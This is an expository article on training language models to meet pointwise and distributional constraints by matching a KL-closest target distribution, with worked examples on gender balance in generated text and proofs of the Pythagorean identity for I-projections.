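# Training language models to satisfy constraints by matching a target distribution

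## Language models as probability distributions over texts

Distributional control changes what a language model writes by changing the probabilities it gives to whole texts. A developer first states requirements, such as that every text must mention sport or that half of the texts must be about women. The developer then works out a target distribution, which meets the requirements and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model, and trains a new model to match it. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) introduced the best-known version, Generation with Distributional Control, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* and tested it on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It is easy to write down a formula that scores each text according to what the developer wants, but most of the difficulty lies in generating texts in proportion to their scores.

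### Generating a text and reading off its probability

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of lecture notes, defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols from an alphabet. In current models the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the set of all tokens is the vocabulary. Almost all of these models are autoregressive, meaning that a neural network computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with new probabilities until it draws a special end-of-sequence token.

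The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In an example from the lecture notes, "The" has probability 0.04 as the first word, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and ending the text there has probability 0.22. The text "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. For texts of realistic length, the product is so small that programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

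Since the probabilities at each step sum to 1, the probabilities of all finite texts also sum to 1, unless the model puts some probability on never stopping. In that case they sum to less than 1, a problem the lecture notes discuss at length. Khalifa and colleagues avoid it by capping the length of a text, which makes the set of possible texts finite, though enormous.

An autoregressive model thus supports two operations: sampling a text, and scoring any given text by computing its probability under the model. Scoring is faster. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that a transformer (the usual network design) computes the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text in one pass, but has to generate text one token at a time. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) built *disco*, a software toolkit for distributional control, around these two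 operations. Some of its objects can draw samples, some can score texts, and a language model has to do both.

The base model, written a, is the pre-trained language model before any control, and a(x) is the probability it gives to the text x. The policy, written π, is the language model in training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) defines a policy as an adjustable distribution that we can sample from and whose probabilities we can evaluate.

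### Scores without a normaliser

An energy-based model drops one of the two operations in exchange for freedom. It is any function P that gives every text a non-negative score. The scores need not sum to 1, so to turn them into probabilities one divides by their total:

p(x) = P(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of P(x) over all texts x.

Z is the normaliser, or partition function. The name "energy" comes from physics, where physicists write P(x) as e^(−E(x)), so a low energy E means a high score.

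Suppose every text must mention sport. We can specify this requirement completely by setting P(x) to a(x) if x mentions sport and to 0 otherwise. This definition depends on the whole text, which is hard to achieve with a rule about the next token. We can also calculate how much more probable x is than x′ without knowing the probability of either, because Z cancels and p(x)/p(x′) equals P(x)/P(x′).

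Z usually can't be computed exactly. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin, Ott and colleagues, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and generates 40 tokens at a time, so an exact sum over the possible continuations would have about 10^188 terms. Z is easier to estimate in the sport example than in most cases, because it is the share of the base model's texts that mention sport. A few thousand samples from the base model would give a decent estimate unless sport is very rare.

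Khalifa and colleagues point out that even someone who knew Z could not produce samples from p. Generating from p token by token requires the probability under p of each possible first token, which means adding up P over every text that begins with that token. This sum depends, for example, on how likely a text that opens with "Yesterday" is to mention sport two hundred tokens later. The base model's next-token probabilities don't include that figure, and the same problem arises at every later token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* includes a proof that every distribution over texts has an exact token-by-token form, but nobody can compute that form for a target of this kind, and a given network may be unable to represent it. Dai and Du note that the sums over possible continuations can be complicated functions of everything written so far, even when the score itself is simple.

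Some methods avoid this problem without training. One is to generate texts from the base model and discard every text without sport. This gives exact samples from p, but if one text in a thousand qualifies, each usable text takes a thousand attempts on average. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead move from one text to another and accept or reject each move according to a ratio of scores, so they don't need Z. Khalifa and colleagues considered these methods and judged that they could be very slow, and in practice it is hard to tell when such a chain has run long enough. Both approaches require extra computation for every text. Training a policy to imitate p does most of that computation once, after which the policy generates like any other language model, though its samples match p only as closely as it has learned to imitate it.

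### The two directions of KL divergence

Imitation needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The methods here mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all x of p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

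The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose there are only two possible texts, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

Suppose p is the target and q is the policy, which is now even more lopsided, at (0.99, 0.01). KL(p‖q) rises to 1.61 nats, and it would grow without limit as the policy's probability for the second text approached zero. KL(q‖p) rises only to 0.64 and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. KL(p‖q), or KL(target‖policy), is called the forward KL, and it penalises the policy for giving little or no probability to texts that the target contains.

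The reverse KL, KL(policy‖target), penalises the policy for producing texts that the target excludes. For example, if the target over two texts is (1, 0) and the policy is (0.9, 0.1), the forward KL is only 0.11 nats, but the reverse KL is infinite because the policy gives positive probability to a text with probability zero under the target. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) attaches the same condition to its formula for the reverse KL. This matters for the sport example because p gives probability zero to every text without sport, while an ordinary language model gives almost every text positive probability.

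The forward KL is the more familiar of the two. Developers lower it when they pre-train a language model by making its training data as probable as possible. The target is then the distribution of the data, and the training texts serve as samples from it. An energy-based target comes without samples, so developers can't estimate the forward KL in the same way, by averaging over texts drawn from the target.

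The standard solution is importance sampling, which draws texts from another model, the proposal q, and corrects for the difference by giving each text x the weight p(x)/q(x). In the two-text example, where p = (0.5, 0.5), a hundred draws from q = (0.9, 0.1) yield about 90 copies of the first text and 10 of the second. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each text has a total weight of about 50, which matches the even split under p. If only the unnormalised score P is available, the weight is P(x)/q(x), and dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown Z. The proposal must be able to produce every text that has nonzero probability under p, and rare texts with large weights make the estimate noisy. If the second text had come up 7 times instead of 10, its estimated share would have been about 40% instead of 50%.

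### Rewards and the KL penalty

Language models are usually trained towards a goal using a reward rather than a target distribution. The reward assigns a number r(x) to each text x. This number could be a rating from a model of human preferences, or simply 1 if the text mentions sport and 0 if it does not. The policy is then trained to increase the average reward of the texts it generates.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest algorithm for this. It samples a text from the policy, computes the reward, and changes the policy's parameters in the direction that makes this text more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward:

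change in parameters ∝ r(x) · ∇ log π(x),

where ∇ log π(x) is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of x fastest. With a reward of 0 or 1, texts about sport become more probable and the others cause no update. The rule needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a classifier, a compiler or a word search, none of which need be differentiable. The price, as Dai and Du explain, is high variance: individual updates point in very different directions. Practitioners reduce it by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average over the other texts in the batch, and then texts with below-average rewards become less probable.

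The average reward contains no reference to the base model. A policy that has forgotten how to write, but mentions sport every time, gets full marks. A KL penalty is the common remedy. The training objective becomes

average of r(x) over the policy's texts − β · KL(π‖a),

with β a number that the developer chooses. In effect each sampled text loses β · log(π(x)/a(x)) from its reward. With β = 0.1, a text that the policy has made about 150 times more probable than it was under the base model loses half a point. The penalty runs in the direction KL(policy‖base model), so it falls hardest on texts that the policy favours and the base model would hardly ever have written.

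Developers still train on objectives of this form. Dymetman describes this type of objective as the one used in GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He also cites work from 2025 that drops the KL penalty on the grounds that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Reward training with a KL penalty has its own target distribution, so it is more closely related to distributional control than it appears.

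### From maximum entropy to distributional control

The principle for choosing the target comes from *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957). Jaynes argued that when we know only a few facts about a probability distribution, such as some averages, we should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out of all those that agree with the facts. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". When the facts are averages, the probability of x is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features of x, with one weight for each known average. Khalifa and colleagues present their target as a generalisation of this distribution, which is the special case where the base model is uniform, giving every text the same probability.

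Ronald Rosenfeld and co-workers took the idea to language around the turn of the century. Language models of the time were mostly n-gram models, which predict each word from the two or three before it and so have no view of the sentence as a whole. Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, worked with models whose features could be any computable property of a sentence, including properties of its grammatical structure. In the full statement of the approach, by Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu in 2001, the probability of a sentence s is

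P₀(s) · exp( λ₁f₁(s) + λ₂f₂(s) + … ) / Z,

where P₀ is a starting model such as an n-gram model, the f's are features and the λ's are their coefficients. Put GPT-2 in place of the n-gram model and this is, nearly symbol for symbol, the form that Khalifa and colleagues use for distributional constraints.

The approach did not catch on widely at the time. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, found such models particularly complicated to train because in practice they required Monte Carlo sampling. Goodman also doubted that they would help much, because a benefit per sentence may be small when divided among all the words, and less demanding techniques could capture much of what the usual features captured. A smaller line of research continued. Ou (2024), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, traces it from models with hand-made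 features in 2015, through neural scoring functions in 2017, to versions that use pre-trained language models in 2023.

Distributional control needed a general way to turn the score back into a model that generates text. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) introduced one, the first distributional policy gradient, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. It resembles REINFORCE but replaces the reward with the target score of a text divided by its probability under the model that produced it. They tested it on artificial strings of 30 zeros and ones, all of which contained a fixed pattern. They first trained an ordinary autoregressive model on examples, then fitted an energy-based model on top of it with a feature for the pattern, and finally trained a policy to imitate the energy-based model. With 500 training strings, the final policy produced the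 pattern about 280 times as often as the ordinary model, on average over several patterns and settings. With 20,000 strings, the ordinary model had already learned the pattern, and the extra steps brought almost no improvement.

In those experiments, the coefficients were fitted so that the average of each feature under the model matched its average in the training set. Generation with Distributional Control, by Khalifa and colleagues, keeps this approach but lets the developer set the averages, so the target can contain 50% biographies of women even if the data contain 7%. More recently, the same view has been applied to models that learn from automatic verifiers, which are programs that mark an answer right or wrong. For these models, Dymetman takes the natural target to be the base model restricted to correct answers, as in the sport example but with correctness in place of sport.

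## Constraints on each text and constraints on the whole distribution

A constraint in this method is a required average. The developer chooses a feature φ, a function that gives every text a number, and a value μ that the feature must have on average over the texts a model p generates:

sum over all x of p(x) · φ(x) = μ.

Khalifa and colleagues call such averages moments. A feature can be a graded score, such as a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is. Their experiments use yes-or-no features, though, where φ(x) is 1 if the text x has some property and 0 otherwise. The average of a yes-or-no feature is the share of the model's texts that have the property.

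### Pointwise, distributional and mixed constraints

Suppose φ is 1 for texts that mention sport and 0 for all others, and the developer sets its target average, μ, to 1. The average can reach 1 only if texts that don't mention sport have zero total probability, so every text the model can produce must mention sport. This is a pointwise constraint. Setting μ to 0 is also a pointwise constraint, but it bans the property from every text, which would suit a feature that detects insults.

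Now suppose φ is 1 for texts that mention a female character, and μ is 0.5. This is a distributional constraint, so no single text can violate it. Even ten texts in a row without a female character are compatible with it, since a model that meets it exactly will produce such a run in about one of every thousand batches of ten. A single text without sport proves that a model breaks the sport constraint, but evidence that a model breaks the 50% constraint is always statistical. In a hundred texts from a model that meets it exactly, the number with a female character will fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

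A mixed constraint (Khalifa and colleagues call it "hybrid") combines the two kinds, for example by requiring that every text mention sport and that half of the texts mention a female character. The following base model, invented for illustration, produces four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Base probability | Sport feature | Female feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, female | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport, not female | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
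| Other, female | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Other, not female | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Of the base model's texts, 20% mention sport and 12% mention a female character. The sport constraint alone removes both kinds of text that don't mention sport ("other") but doesn't set the balance between women and men. The female constraint alone requires the probabilities of the two female kinds to add up to 0.5 and doesn't remove any texts. The mixed constraint removes the "other" texts and gives each of the two sport kinds a probability of 0.5.

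### Too many solutions, or none

The 50% constraint alone allows many distributions, some of them odd. For example, a model could put half of its probability on "sport, not female" and half on "other, female". Half of its texts would then mention a woman, as required, but none of its texts about sport would.

The mixed constraint fixes the probability of each kind of text, but not which texts of that kind the model writes. A model that produces only "She won the race" and "He won the race", each half of the time, satisfies it. Khalifa and colleagues remark that a model can satisfy a purely pointwise constraint by producing a single suitable sentence. Constraints therefore can't define the target by themselves, so the method also requires the target to stay as close as possible to the base model. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025)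 addresses the same problem in models of proteins and images as well as text. It also notes that many models may satisfy a given constraint, and chooses the one closest to the base model in KL divergence.

Constraints can also contradict each other. Suppose a developer asks for sport in 90% of texts, a female character in 50%, and both together in 30%. Each figure is reasonable on its own, but the share of texts with sport or a female character would have to be 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is impossible. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues asked for 40% art, 40% science, 10% sports, and 10% business and politics among generated biographies. These figures add up to 100%, so if no biography could belong to two categories, raising one figure without lowering another would make the constraints impossible to satisfy.

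Khalifa and colleagues show that a unique target exists by using a theorem from *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial by Csiszár and Shields (2004). The theorem assumes that at least one distribution meets all the constraints. The corresponding theorem of Smith and colleagues makes a slightly stronger assumption, that the required averages lie strictly inside the range reachable by reweighting the base model's texts. A pointwise constraint requires an average of exactly 1, which is on the edge of that range unless the base model already meets the constraint. Their theorem therefore covers distributional constraints but generally not pointwise ones, while the one that Khalifa and colleagues use covers both.

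### What a feature measures

A constraint acts on the feature, which is only a proxy for what the developer cares about. Khalifa and colleagues detected biographies of women with a rule based on the share of pronouns in the text that were female (she, her, hers, herself). Their samples were 40 tokens long, which leaves room for a pronoun or two. In one printed sample, an "american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" is then referred to as "he", so the rule would not count the biography as female based on the printed extract.

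For professions, they used word lists. "Player" is on the sports list, "conductor" on the art list, and "lawyer", "communist" and "queen" on the list for business and politics. Searching for these words would classify a chess player under sports and a railway conductor under art. These errors may be tolerable when testing whether the method can move a measured average, but they matter much more if somebody wants to claim that the resulting model is fair.

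Pronouns are even less reliable for identifying a character's gender in longer texts. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) rejected them for stories because "she" may refer to a minor character and a first-person narrator may never get a third-person pronoun. Instead, it extracted the main character's name and inferred a gender from it. The inferred gender matched human labels in 98.77% of 3,000 stories, but the method requires a named main character.

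A feature's scores also need to be chosen carefully, because different distributions can have the same average. Smith and colleagues scored a story's main character as −1 for male, 0 for ambiguous and 1 for female, and required an average of 0. An even mix of women and men meets this requirement, but so does a model whose characters are all of ambiguous gender. Graded scores have the same weakness, because an average positivity of 0.5 can come from half rave and half scathing reviews or from only lukewarm ones. In the gender example, using separate yes-or-no features for female and male characters, each with a required average of 0.5, would ensure that half the characters are female and half are male.

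### All output, or the output for each prompt

The biography model of Khalifa and colleagues generated text without a prompt, so "half of all texts" had only one meaning. Most people now give language models prompts, so the requirement can apply either to the average over everything the model writes, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it, or to the average for each prompt separately. If every prompt gives 50% women, the overall share is 50%, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a nurse and always yield a woman, while the other half ask for an engineer and always yield a man. The overall share of women is 50%, but it will fall if users ask for engineers more often.

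Real models come fairly close to this caricature. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used four models to generate over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while the most common gender made up 99% of profiles for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5. The majority gender did not always match the real workforce. For example, 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models made most of their chefs women. On average across occupations, women were only modestly over-represented compared with US labour statistics, so an audit of that average alone would have missed nearly all of these patterns.

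The natural remedy is to give each prompt its own target distribution. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extends the method this way, training one policy to match the targets on average across prompts, such as documents to summarise. Its constraints are pointwise, for example that a generated Python function must compile.

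Smith and colleagues set distributional constraints for each prompt. When Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, wrote children's stories that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of them, although 41% of US lawyers were women in 2024. They required gender parity for each profession separately and trained a single set of additional parameters for all of them. They then tested six professions left out of training. The stories became more balanced for four of these and less balanced for two. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that developers can't rely on a constraint for some prompts to carry over to others, and nobody can list every prompt in advance.

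Writing the desired shares into the prompt is much simpler than training, but a model writes each reply without seeing the others, so it can follow the instruction only by randomising in the right proportions. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested this on occupations in the US and the UK in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. They measured the average gap between the required and observed shares of each gender. With a 50% target, a gap of 0.5 means that every occupation came out entirely male or entirely female. Without any instruction, the gap was about 0.31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. Stating the target in the prompt increased it to between 0.33 and 0.41 for Qwen and reduced it to between 0.20 and 0.24 for Llama.

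Jiang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. With the 50% target, it left a gap of 0.500 for every model they tested. Their own method adds a special token for each gender to the vocabulary. The model learns to draw one of these tokens first, with the required probabilities, and then to write a text that fits it. This turns a requirement on whole texts into a requirement on a single token, and it reduced the gap to between 0.05 and 0.09 for the same Qwen and Llama models. But ordinary fine-tuning on texts in the right proportions did about as well on the 50% target, with gaps between 0.05 and 0.08. The special tokens helped more when the targets were real workforce shares, which differ between occupations.

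### Social bias, and what equal counts leave out

Khalifa and colleagues present distributional constraints as a remedy for social bias. Only about 7% of their starting model's biographies were about women. This bias is a property of the whole distribution, since a single biography of a man is not biased. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) explain in a blog post that earlier methods of control could only impose a property on every output, which would replace one bias with another. Likewise, training a model only to maximise a reward for each text about a woman does nothing to stop the share of such texts from rising past half.

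This argument supports constraining the distribution, but it doesn't determine the target share. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six frontier models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. The right share might be 33%, as among actual US chief executives, or 49.8%, as in the population, or 50%, or there might be no right share. Zheng and colleagues argue that using the workforce share needs a specific justification, such as a wish to simulate the workforce, because that share reflects past hiring, including any discrimination. For fiction set in the present, they prefer population shares.

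The choice of target makes little difference in the chief executive example, where all the candidate targets are below what the models produced and a sample of 30 is too small to distinguish 49.8% from 50%. It makes a large difference elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues scored 51,840 generated characters on their distance from population shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rescored them against equal shares for every category. The distance changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. Much of this change presumably comes from attributes such as religion, where equal shares would be far from the population's.

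Even a well-chosen share is a poor measure of how a text portrays people. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that bias takes forms other than under-representation and may need more complex control. Chen and colleagues found good evidence of this in stories about 106 occupations from ten models. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. (GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, had the opposite skew, with 82% men.) Although the models had added women in almost every occupation, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male still matched people's stereotypes better than it matched US labour statistics, for all ten models.

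A 50% constraint for each occupation would remove that order, but it would not affect what happens in the stories. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, cites earlier work finding that GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power. Similarly, *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) reports that stereotypes in film and television have stayed largely stable even though more women now play leading roles. Balance on one attribute also doesn't guarantee balance on another. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gender gap of only about 2% across occupations, but gaps above 10% for ethnicity and for gender and ethnicity combined.

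Developers can turn some of these concerns into further constraints. Suppose half of the stories are about women and half about men, and the developer wants descriptions of looks to be equally common in both. A suitable feature is 1 if a story dwells on a woman's looks, −1 if it dwells on a man's, and 0 otherwise, with a required average of 0. But each stereotype needs its own feature and a working detector, and the constraints cover only the stereotypes the developer has thought of.

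## The closest distribution that satisfies the constraints

To state the problem exactly, let C be the set of all distributions over texts that meet the constraints. The target distribution p is the member of C with the smallest KL divergence from the base model:

p = the q in C that minimises KL(q‖a).

KL(q‖a) is large when q often produces texts that the base model would hardly ever write. The model from the previous section writes only "She won the race" and "He won the race", each half of the time. If the base model gives each sentence a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence of this model from the base model is ln(500,000) ≈ 13.1 nats. In the four-kind example, the closest distribution that satisfies the same constraints has a divergence of only 2.12 nats.

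The reversed divergence, KL(a‖q), would not work for pointwise constraints. These constraints usually force q to give zero probability to texts the base model can write, so KL(a‖q) would be infinite for every candidate q and could not rank them.

Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions*, calls the minimiser the I-projection of a onto C. There is at most one. If two distributions meet the constraints, so does any mixture of them, because the mixture has the same required averages. KL(q‖a) is strictly convex in q, so a mixture of two equally close distributions would be closer to the base model than either, and neither could be the minimiser.

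### The filtered model

When every constraint is pointwise, the solution needs no optimisation. Call a text valid if it meets all the constraints, and let b(x) be 1 if the text x is valid and 0 otherwise. Let A be the base satisfaction rate, the share of the base model's texts that are valid. The filtered model has the score P(x) = a(x)·b(x), where a(x) is the base model's probability of x. These scores add up to A, so dividing by A gives each valid text the probability p(x) = a(x)/A and every other text zero.

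To prove that this is the target, take any distribution q that produces only valid texts. For every text that q can produce, a(x) = A·p(x). Therefore

KL(q‖a) = sum over x of q(x) · log( q(x) / (A·p(x)) )

= sum over x of q(x) · log( q(x)/p(x) ) + log(1/A)

= KL(q‖p) + log(1/A).

The term log(1/A) is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p) is zero if q is the filtered model and positive otherwise. So the filtered model is the unique closest distribution, and its divergence from the base model is log(1/A). Dymetman gives this proof in an appendix to the paper on binary rewards.

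The filtered model's KL divergence from the base model depends only on how rare valid texts are. If half of the base model's texts are valid, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Khalifa and colleagues required GPT-2 to use particular words, including "US", which originally appeared in about 0.7% of its texts, and "Wikileaks", which appeared in about 0.008%. The divergences for these two words are 5.0 and 9.4 nats. With "Wikileaks", each valid text is about 12,500 times as probable under the filtered model as under the base model.

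*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that the filtered model is also the base model conditioned, in the usual probabilistic sense, on the text being valid, so discarding the base model's invalid texts gives exact samples from the filtered model.

Forbidding invalid tokens during generation gives a different distribution from the filtered model. Kim and colleagues discuss a constraint that bans the token "bad". Removing "bad" from the options at each step and rescaling the other probabilities would ensure that no text contains it. But suppose, with invented figures, that the base model opens half of its texts with "The weather was" and half with "The food was", and continues with "bad" 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% after the second. Valid texts about the weather and food then have probabilities 0.05 and 0.45 under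 the base model, so the filtered model writes about the weather 10% of the time and about food 90% of the time. Token removal leaves the openings at 50% each, which over-represents the opening that more often leads to "bad". Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.20 nats, against 0.69 for the filtered model. The difference of 0.51 is the KL(q‖p) term in the proof.

### The general solution

A distributional constraint keeps all the texts and changes their probabilities. In the four-kind example, 12% of the base model's texts mention a female character. Suppose the constraint requires half of them to do so. Csiszár and Shields show that when a constraint fixes the shares of groups that don't overlap, the closest distribution multiplies all the probabilities in each group by one factor. Changing the relative probabilities of texts within a group would increase the divergence. Here the factors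 are 0.5/0.12 ≈ 4.17 for texts with a female character and 0.5/0.88 ≈ 0.57 for the rest.

The ratio of the factors is 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.33. Its natural logarithm, 1.99, is the coefficient λ of the feature φ(x), which is 1 if the text x mentions a female character and 0 if not. We get the same distribution by giving every text the score a(x)·exp(1.99·φ(x)) and then dividing each score by the sum of all the scores.

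With several constraints, or with graded features, the solution keeps this form:

P(x) = a(x) · exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … ).

Distributions of this kind make up an exponential family, with one member for each choice of coefficients. The base model is the member whose coefficients are all zero. The standard derivation of the formula uses Lagrange multipliers, as set out in Tulsiani's (2025) lecture notes, *Information and Coding Theory*. One adds to KL(q‖a) a multiple of the amount by which q misses each constraint, then sets the derivative with respect to each probability q(x) to zero. Since the derivative of q(x)·log(q(x)/a(x)) is log(q(x)/a(x)) + 1, log(q(x)/a(x)) must equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the features at the minimum. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

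A shorter proof appears in Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. It takes the exponential form as given and checks that nothing can beat it, without any calculus. Let p be a member of the family, with coefficients λ and normaliser Z. By definition, log(p(x)/a(x)) = λ·φ(x) − log Z, where λ·φ(x) is short for the weighted sum of features. Now average both sides over texts drawn from an arbitrary distribution q whose average features are μ_q. The left side becomes KL(q‖a) − KL(q‖p), so

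KL(q‖a) − KL(q‖p) = λ·μ_q − log Z.

The right side depends on q only through its average features, and all distributions in C have the same average features. If p itself meets the constraints, we can find the value of the right side by putting p in place of q, which gives KL(p‖a) − 0. Hence, for every q that meets the constraints,

KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖a).

Since KL(q‖p) is positive unless q equals p, p is the unique closest distribution.

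The proof works only if some choice of coefficients meets the constraints. For a finite set of texts, Dymetman shows that such coefficients exist if the required averages are strictly inside the reachable range, which Smith and colleagues also assume. In the example we could get λ directly from the four probabilities, but for a real language model developers have to estimate it from samples, as the next section explains.

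### What the Pythagorean identity guarantees

The last equation is the Pythagorean identity. KL divergence behaves here like squared distance in a right triangle with corners q, p and a. The right angle is at p, so KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖a) add up to KL(q‖a). In the proof for the filtered model, KL(p‖a) was log(1/A).

If a distribution meets the constraints, its divergence from the base model equals the target p's divergence from the base model plus exactly its own divergence from p. So any distribution that meets the constraints and is nearly as close to the base model as p must also be close to p.

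The identity is also useful when developers have stated only part of what they want. Suppose the constraints hold for an ideal distribution q that nobody can write down. Then p is closer to q than the base model is, by exactly KL(p‖a). For example, let the ideal be the odd model from the previous section, which puts half of its probability on "sport, not female" and half on "other, female". The base model is 1.32 nats from this ideal, and the target for 50% female is 0.88 nats from it. The difference, 0.43 nats, is the target's own divergence from the base model. The target is closer by this amount to any ideal in which half of the texts mention a female character. If the true proportion is 30%, this improvement is not guaranteed.

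Some constraints set a limit instead of an exact value, such as "at least half of the texts". If the base model already respects the limit, the target is the base model itself. Otherwise, the closest solution meets the limit exactly, so requiring at least 50% female gives the same target as requiring exactly 50%. An exercise by Tulsiani shows that the identity becomes an inequality for such constraints: KL(q‖a) is at least the sum of the other two terms. The target is therefore still closer than the base model to every acceptable distribution, by at least KL(p‖a).

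### Infinite coefficients

With a single yes-or-no feature, the coefficient for a required share μ has a simple formula, which Dymetman derives along with the cost:

λ = log( μ/(1−μ) ) + log( (1−A)/A ).

For the sport feature in the four-kind example, where A is 0.2, this gives the following values.

| Required share of sport | Coefficient λ | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
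| 50% | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 3.58 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 5.98 | 1.54 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.61 |

The coefficient λ grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, because multiplying the scores of sport texts by a finite factor exp(λ) always leaves the other texts with some probability. But the divergence levels off at −log 0.2, its value for the filtered model, and increases by only 0.07 nats as the share goes from 99% to 100%.

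A large finite coefficient is therefore a good substitute for an infinite one. It keeps the relative probabilities of the valid texts exactly right, and its only error is the small share of invalid texts that remains. With λ = 10, about one text in 5,500 would lack sport. How large λ must be depends on A. For "Wikileaks", λ = 10 would put the word in only 64% of texts, and λ = 15 in 99.6%. The effect of a given coefficient thus depends on the base model, which is also why the strength of a KL penalty, closely related to 1/λ, is hard to interpret.

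The theorem that Khalifa and colleagues take from Csiszár and Shields deals with pointwise constraints by adding a condition to the score:

P(x) = a(x) · exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … ) if at least one distribution in C can produce x, and 0 otherwise.

If all the constraints are pointwise, only the valid texts pass the condition. Every feature equals 1 on these texts, so the exponential is a constant that cancels in normalisation, and the formula reduces to the filtered model. For distributional constraints such as 50% female, every text passes, so the condition has no effect.

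Constraints can rule out texts even when none of them is pointwise. Suppose a developer asks for a female character in 50% of texts, and for a female character together with sport in 50% of texts. Together, these constraints imply that every text with a female character is about sport, so "other, female" must have probability zero. Spotting such implications among many constraints is hard, so Khalifa and colleagues use the plain exponential form whenever any constraint is distributional. By the theorem, this form can approximate the target as closely as desired, with some coefficients tending to plus or minus infinity. Khalifa and colleagues cap those coefficients at a large value. For purely pointwise constraints, they use a(x)·b(x) directly.

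The target also gives positive probability to every text that some distribution in C could produce, as Csiszár and Shields prove. A distribution that gives such a text zero probability can't minimise the divergence, because the logarithm makes the divergence fall infinitely steeply as that text's probability starts to rise from zero.

### The four-kind example, solved

The target for each set of constraints is now a matter of arithmetic.

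| Kind of text | Base model | 50% female | All sport | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, female | 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sport, not female | 0.18 | 0.102 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Other, female | 0.10 | 0.417 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, not female | 0.70 | 0.398 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from base model (nats) | 0 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 2.12 |

The 50% constraint on its own lowers the share of texts about sport from 20% to 18.6%, even though sport isn't part of the constraint. In the base model, one in six texts with a female character is about sport, compared with about one in five of the others. The target keeps both of these rates but contains more texts with a female character.

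The sport constraint also reduces the share of texts with a female character from 12% to 10%, so applying it alone would make the imbalance slightly worse.

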